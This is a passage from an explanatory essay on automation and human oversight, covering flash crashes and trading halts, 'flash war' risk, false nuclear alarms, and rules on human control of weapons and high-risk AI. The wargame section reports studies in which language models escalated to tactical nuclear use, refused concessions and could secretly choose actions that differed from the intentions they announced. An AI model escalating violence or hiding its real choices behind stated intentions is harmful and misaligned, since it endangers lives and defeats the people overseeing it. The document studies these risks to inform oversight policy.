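Chilton wanted a standard system of brief trading halts for any commodity or share whose price swung too sharply. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. In September the SEC extended the rule to more shares and some funds.

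The CME still uses pauses like the one that ended the E-mini's fall. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a rule that applies when a price moves more than a set amount within a set time. The computer either deletes the order responsible or pauses the market for a few seconds. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, which CME Group says helps to restore proper prices.

Later trading halts have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, an improved version of the SEC's rule halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. China introduced a halt for its whole stock market in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week. Investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, so the rule may have sped up the fall it was meant to slow. In March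 2020, as the pandemic spread, American exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four separate days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although prices sometimes kept falling.

Trading halts therefore work best against a feedback loop, because they interrupt it. They can do little about a fall caused by bad news, because the news is still bad when trading resumes 15 minutes later. Nobody knows how many crashes halts have prevented, because there is no comparable market without them.

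A limit also has to be built into the software. A rule from November 2010 already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset financial limits. Knight's reviewers decided the firm complied, and its chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed its compliance. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Scharre's "flash war"

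The defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that armed systems could start a "flash war" by reacting to each other as trading programs do. A patrol drone might mistake a rival's manoeuvre for an attack and fire. The rival's machines would return fire, other machines nearby would join in, and leaders on both sides would learn of a battle that neither had ordered.

To judge how bad such a failure could be, Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the system's "damage potential", which is the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon, the surroundings, the speed of attack, the range, the ammunition and the delay before someone intervenes. A rough version for a group of identical weapons is:

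damage potential = number of weapons × wrong attacks per minute × minutes until correction

Suppose that 50 drones share a flaw, each makes a mistaken attack every two minutes, and their commander needs six minutes to notice and stop them. They could make 150 mistaken attacks. If the commander needed only one minute, the total would be about 25. Giving each drone a single missile would cap the total at 50, and like the limits set before a drone's launch, this cap would hold however slowly the commander reacted.

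Scharre's measure also covers flaws that an entire fleet shares. He describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, a problem that testing had missed. He cites estimates that even very careful programmers leave 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them probably harmless.

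He prefers to keep a person in the loop where possible, to limit the damage after a first mistake. This works only if the person learns of that mistake in time. The captain of USS Gettysburg had not learned of his first mistake when he fired at a second friendly jet.

### How far the comparison holds

The CME could stop all E-mini trading at once, but no authority can pause two opposing armies. A country that stopped its own machines would risk losing them if the other side kept firing. Governments could agree in advance on a shared signal to stop, but each would have to trust that the other's machines would stop and that nobody could fake the signal.

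Exchanges also cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices on 6 May. Crews can abort some missiles in flight, but nobody can undo a strike after it lands, and the deaths it causes may give leaders a reason to retaliate even if they accept that the strike was an accident.

Rival armies know less about each other's systems than an exchange knows about its traders. Trading firms keep their programs secret from competitors, but the exchange sees every order and regulators can demand records. Armies hide how their systems work and try to trick enemy systems, for example by sending them false data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced AI model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It concludes that a treaty on such models could not realistically be enforced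 today.

These differences would make a flash war harder to stop than a flash crash, but other differences make it harder to start. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, whereas a jet flying at 250 metres per second needs nearly seven minutes to cover 100 km. Weapons also run out of ammunition, and while prices in one market affect others automatically, a clash between drones spreads only if commanders have authorised other weapons to join in. A local exchange of fire that lasts a few minutes therefore seems much more plausible than a full war fought before anyone notices. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since software can spread without a weapon having to travel to its target. The greater danger may come after an exchange of fire, when leaders have to decide how to respond without knowing who or what started it.

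### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a future crisis in which both sides had autonomous forces. Human players chose how much freedom to give their machines. Some gave them more in order to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was one exploratory game, and its designers had to assume how future machines would behave, so it cannot show how likely such escalation is. The players' choices are still informative because some loosened control during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

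More recent experiments replaced the leaders with language models. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models each directed invented countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally took extremely violent ones.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other or against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight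 options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, but only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

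Payne also built accidents into the games. The computer occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of these were accidents of this kind, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step in both, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

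A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

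Some of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn:

chance of nuclear use in a game = 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

That is still well below the 64 to 86 per cent that Payne found. The models he tested had a contest to win and an opponent who could threaten them, while those in the larger study gave a single piece of advice. So a model that seems restrained when answering one question may behave differently after ten rounds of provocation.

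The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that asking again might bring the opposite advice.

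None of these experiments shows what the models would do in a real crisis. Companies have since released newer models, and a model may treat a simulation as a game in which nobody dies. Comparisons with people are also scarce. In a simulated conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which models played a bargaining game over Greenland, recommends having people play the same game but included no human players. Without such comparisons, it is hard to say whether a model's escalation is a flaw or an imitation of how people behave.

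### Two false nuclear alarms

Nuclear warning systems have raised false alarms, and people had time to doubt them. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. *Machine Failing* attributes the error to data from a training tape that entered the system during a brief circuit failure at a ground station. The United States began preparing to respond, and fighters took off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

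On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, expected a real first strike to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, so he refused to report the alarm as a confirmed attack. He told the BBC 30 years later that it was lucky he had been on shift that night.

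Petrov kept a false report from reaching Soviet leaders, who would have had very little time to judge it. Arab News credits him with preventing a nuclear strike, but no one can know whether he did. His superiors would have had to believe the report and decide to retaliate, and Soviet ground radars would have shown no missiles.

Missiles took about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so the officers had minutes to think, while the trading programs of 2010 had left people only seconds. The Americans could also compare the alarm with direct data from their sensors, and Petrov could compare it with his idea of what an attack should look like. An officer with the same half-hour but only the computer's display would have had much less reason to doubt the alarm. A faster system that acted on the warning by itself would have left them no chance to make these comparisons.

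Two alarms that ended well cannot show how reliably people catch such errors. Petrov's reasoning would have been wrong if the attack had been real but small, and he thought other officers might have passed the report on. The cases do support keeping people in the loop for decisions where waiting a few minutes would do little harm compared with a wrong decision.

### Whether it has already happened

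No publicly documented war or battle has begun because automated systems reacted to each other. Hehir warns that autonomous weapons could cause accidental conflict and mentions the drone boat that capsized a tug in California, but that accident involved no rival machine and no shooting. People decided to fire at the Iranian airliner in 1988.

In the closest cases, automatic gunfire hit USS Missouri in 1991 and a Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003. Both incidents were between forces on the same side, in wars already under way. In each, one machine's output (chaff in 1991, probably radar pulses in 2003) created a false target for another, but neither incident set off a cycle of return fire.

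This record is somewhat reassuring because automatic air defences have operated near hostile forces for decades. But most of them fire at incoming missiles and aircraft, not at the enemy's launchers, so two such systems have little cause to react to each other. Drones that choose their own targets are new, and few armies have used them against an opponent that also has them. If two opposing groups of these drones did start a fight, investigators might also struggle to prove that the drones started it, because some of them send back no video and two governments that blamed each other would hold the rest of the evidence.

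## Rules that require human control

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for another two. The United States has its own policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09. Article 14 of the European Union's law on civilian AI covers human oversight. Each is meant to keep a person in charge of the machine, but they differ in what that person must be able to do.

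| | Directive 3000.09 | The Geneva text | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention | "High-risk" civilian AI, for example in hiring, policing and medical devices |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Control and human judgment", to comply with the law of war | Effective oversight while the system is in use |
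| Status in December 2026 | 2023 version, with a revision overdue | Not binding; governments have until 2028 to develop it | Law, but companies need not comply until December 2027 at the earliest |

### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The definition includes weapons that an operator can stop, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

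The American directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials have explained that the appropriate level varies from weapon to weapon, and that judgment need not mean direct control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to switch the weapon on. The directive therefore does not require a person in the loop, approving each attack, or even on the loop, watching and able to intervene.

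Pentagon officials describe their practice as stricter. One said in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. But the story also describes new targeting guidance, approved in April without public disclosure. According to the guidance, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it, and the speed of future wars may even require "completely autonomous systems".

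The directive is more specific about equipment. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and follow clear steps to turn its functions on and off. A weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. These rules would make it hard to defend the Patriot design in which an order to ready a launcher could also fire it.

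The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast or large attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. These weapons must still allow appropriate human judgement. The exemption makes sense because nobody could approve each shot in time. But Patriot and Phalanx are used for this kind of defence, and limiting them to objects did not protect the three airmen whose aircraft Patriot had classified as missiles.

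In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI, a Russian-language news site summarising a Washington Post report. None is known to have appeared by early December either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress may also add requirements, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

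Pentagon staff do not always follow the department's guidance on AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, which the Government Accountability Office published in October. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The principles are not binding and are separate from Directive 3000.09, and the sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects. Still, the survey suggests that a requirement to monitor a weapon would need money and staff to support it.

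### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, spot faults, interpret its output, reject or reverse its decisions, and bring it to a safe stop. They must also stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

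The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a German frigate's crew will not have to meet Article 14, though a German company that uses software to rank job applicants will. Cars are also largely outside the Act because the EU approves them under separate vehicle laws, but the EU must take Article 14 into account when it writes rules for AI in vehicles.

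Companies were due to comply from August 2026. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The EU cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A member of the European Parliament called this "a loophole" that rewards companies for selling risky systems early (Soares, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026). Organisations that use high-risk systems must still choose competent people to oversee them (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

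Holbrook's experiments give reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, offers much protection. Most participants gave way when the robot disagreed with them, even though they had been warned that it could be wrong. A stop button is also limited, because it helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The word "effectively" gives regulators grounds to reject oversight that exists only on paper, but Article 14 does not specify how they should measure effectiveness.

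### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a list of elements for a possible future agreement. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, says the elements include control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of war, a requirement that people can understand a weapon's likely effects, and measures on responsibility.

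The experts classify a weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained how to treat weapons sent against several targets. Suppose an officer identifies a particular convoy and sends a drone against it. The drone seems to fall outside the definition because a person chose that specific group of targets. If the officer instead sets the drone to find and attack any military lorry, it falls within the definition because the drone determines which objects are military lorries.

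The meaning of "control" is less clear. The previous year's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair then moved this idea from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The move suggested a new duty. Turkey accepted the final text only on the understanding that control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

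Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats weakened the text over about 15 hours at the end of the talks. The diplomats reportedly removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that a person check targets chosen by AI before an attack. The session was closed, but public statements support part of this account. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

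The missing guidance matters more to a supervisor than the missing check. The deleted rule would not have ensured a useful review, because an officer could satisfy it by looking at a file for 20 seconds. If the rule had applied to every target, it could also have stopped a ship from defending itself automatically against missiles, though an exception for incoming weapons could have solved this.

### Who wanted a binding treaty

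The Convention's members then held their five-yearly review conference. It opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. They chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

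Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

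Supporters argue that clear common rules would protect civilians and stop each country from interpreting the law in its own way. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups say autonomous weapons could also weaken accountability for unlawful killings. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

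The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States instead proposed spending five years writing non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. American and Russian officials argue that existing law is enough. Russia also told the preparatory meeting in September that these weapons can make attacks less harmful, and that each country should decide how to control them. The American delegation said the experts needed more time to work out how the law applies. India wanted more discussion first, warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries face different threats.

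The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the Convention's 128 members. The Red Cross cites 163 states that called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, though a state that wants an instrument may not want it to be binding. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Willing countries could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. It would not bind the military powers that stayed out, but it might put pressure on them.

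Making the September text binding would not by itself change much for a supervisor. If Turkey's reading is right, a country could sign it and keep its existing procedures. Precise guidelines in armies' training manuals could change more, even without a treaty.

### Four standards and twenty missiles

Much of the disagreement is about what people must control. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and applied it to individual attacks. It said people need a predictable and reliable weapon, accurate information about the target and surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and a system that holds someone accountable. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar test in 2015. They said operators should make conscious decisions with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and should use weapons that designers have tested for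 effective control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a broader definition of human control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as a reason to spare a civilian. Someone involved in its design or use must also understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A weapon could meet both conditions even with nobody at the console.

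Others would place human authority earlier. Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting, argued in 2019 that pilots often release guided bombs at coordinates chosen by others and may never see the target. Control is already spread across planning, intelligence and legal review, so looking only at the final decision misses most of it. Under Kate Devitt's "meaningful human command", a commander sets out in writing, in advance, what a weapon may do and accepts responsibility for it. These instructions are modelled on those that patients leave for their future medical care.

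In 2019, the engineer and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification," in which officials would use rigorous testing to certify that a weapon performs well enough before anyone uses it. She prefers this to requiring human control, which she thinks can give false comfort because people are slow and unreliable under pressure. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because robots feel no fear or anger and can hold fire even when that risks their own destruction. If so, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

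To compare these standards, suppose twenty missiles approach a ship together. As in the opening section's slower case, the operator has 68 seconds and needs 33 seconds to judge one missile.

time available per missile = 68 s ÷ 20 = 3.4 s

| Standard | What people do | Result for the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Control over each attack | Approve every missile separately | One officer deals with two, and eighteen get through |
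| Human command | Set limits on targets, area and time before the attack | The system can fire at all twenty within those limits |
| Certification | Test the system before the ship sails | It can fire at all twenty if conditions match the tests |
| Fewest mistaken attacks | Choose the arrangement with the best expected results | Probably automatic fire |

A supporter of the first standard could reasonably treat the twenty missiles as one attack. A single approval would take 33 seconds and leave 35 to spare. But the officer would be judging the missiles as a group and might overlook a friendly jet among them.

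That jet is also a problem for the other standards. A captain could limit automatic fire to fast objects flying just above the sea, which would protect a jet descending slowly from higher up. Broader limits might not, and Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a Tornado. Certification requires a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system mistakes fewer than one friendly jet in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 passes without a single error:

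passes needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

The certificate would also apply only to conditions like those in the tests. The tests are unlikely to include shared radar interference or a broken IFF system unless someone thinks to add them.

Under Arkin's standard, the better arrangement for the same ship can change from day to day. The next table illustrates this with invented figures. Interceptors stop nine missiles in ten, the automatic mode mistakes one friendly jet in 50 for a missile, and an officer who approves each shot mistakes one in 200.

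| Situation | Who fires | Missiles that hit | Friendly jets attacked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles at once, 1 jet nearby | Officer approves each shot | 18.2 | 0.005 |
| 20 missiles at once, 1 jet nearby | Automatic | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 missile and 40 jets during a day | Officer approves each shot | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 missile and 40 jets during a day | Automatic | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Automatic fire is clearly better during the mass attack and worse on the quiet day, so a human captain would still have to decide when to switch modes. Arkin's standard also depends on records of mistaken attacks that armed forces rarely publish and sometimes do not have. Its critics object that nobody may be held responsible for a death if no person chose the target, even if fewer people die overall.

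The strongest arrangement for the ship combines command with certification, because a captain can set sensible limits only if tests have shown how the system behaves within them. When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, people have time to control each attack, and there are fewer reasons to accept less control.

### Whether practice has already lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have been defining human control through their practices. Over several decades, they automated one air defence task after another. Each step seemed reasonable, but operators lost the time and understanding to question the machine. Governments came to regard this as normal, so having a person who can do little more than press a button may now count as appropriate human control. Bode and Watts fear that this weak standard will spread from missile defence to other weapons.

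The directive's exemption for fast defence supports the argument, because it reduces scrutiny of the weapons whose operators have the least time. The Pentagon's new targeting guidance also fits the argument, because systems that start actions under human monitoring would give people in other kinds of targeting a role much like a Patriot operator's.

A defender of current practice could reply that the speed of incoming missiles forced the change. A missile carries nobody, and a crew that insisted on judging each one would often die. A government that accepts automatic fire at missiles need not accept it against lorries or people, and rules can distinguish these cases. Practice has also become stricter at times. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, and instructors later taught crews to doubt the computer.

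This reply justifies letting the machine fire, but not calling a badly trained operator a safeguard. Bode and Watts have shown how the weaker standard could spread, but the new guidance describes future systems and is not evidence that the standard has already spread.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because officials can answer any objection by promising that a person will check the output. If the system fails, officials can blame that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

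After the Tempe crash, for example, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but her conviction did not address the company's decisions that had left her as the only safeguard.

The best reply to Green is that poor oversight can still be better than none. The supervisor in the opening section's example missed a third of the machine's errors but caught the rest. Dropping an oversight rule might remove the false reassurance, but a company might then also remove the stop button and the trained staff. Article 14 partly addresses Green's concern by requiring developers to make oversight possible, instead of leaving the whole task to the person at the screen.

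Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that people can oversee it, and submit to public review before adopting it. He wrote about government decisions such as those in courts and welfare offices, and public review would be difficult for secret weapons. But a military could still produce the evidence and show it to independent inspectors with security clearance. His objection applies much more strongly to rules that only require a person to be present than to rules that require proof that the person can do the job.

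### What a testable requirement would contain

Such proof would need to show how long people have to intervene, how many errors they catch and how much work they can handle. Inspectors could measure each of these before a system enters service and again afterwards.

To check that there is enough time to intervene, they could run realistic simulations and require the operator to act in time in at least 95 per cent of trials. With a limit based on the average, a system could pass even if the slowest operators acted too late, and the same problem arises with drivers. A crew that had to approve each shot against twenty missiles would fail this test. The Navy could still use automatic fire, but it could no longer count the operator as a check on each shot and would have to justify the weapon through testing and limits set in advance.

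Inspectors would measure detection by planting known errors, such as a school labelled as a barracks, in a practice target list. They would also have to count the correct targets that reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent, but if they catch eight out of ten, it could be between about 44 and 97 per cent.

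Airport security services already do something similar. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. It then tells the screener that the weapon was not real, which limits the confusion Bainbridge feared when she warned against artificial failures. The practice also makes rare signals more frequent, which should help people stay alert. For live target lists, the software would need a reliable way to stop planted errors from reaching a launch crew.

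A workload limit can use the share of time that reviewers are busy:

share of time busy = cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ (60 × number of reviewers)

If a proper review takes five minutes and the limit on reviewing is 70 per cent of a person's time, one person can handle about eight targets an hour. The soldier who used Maven estimated that he could approve 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Under this limit, his commander would have to add reviewers, slow down or produce evidence that 45 seconds is enough.

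People would try to get around such limits. Crews may perform better when they know inspectors are watching, and a commander who needs more targets has a reason to record short reviews as thorough ones. Surprise tests and automatic time records would make this harder. Governments would also have to decide how many missed errors to accept, a decision they cannot make from test results alone.

None of the three rules includes these measurements. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test weapons realistically and train operators, but it sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch and no maximum workload. The Geneva experts agreed on general measures to reduce risk, and France listed the technical details of testing among the subjects the experts still have to discuss. The closest equivalent in Article 14 is the requirement that a second person confirm a biometric match. European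 standards bodies could add thresholds to the technical standards they are still writing.

Some road rules set firm time limits. Under UN Regulation 157, after a level 3 car signals its driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency stop by itself. California requires remote staff to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Meeting either limit does not show that the driver or remote worker would notice a mistake the car had not detected.
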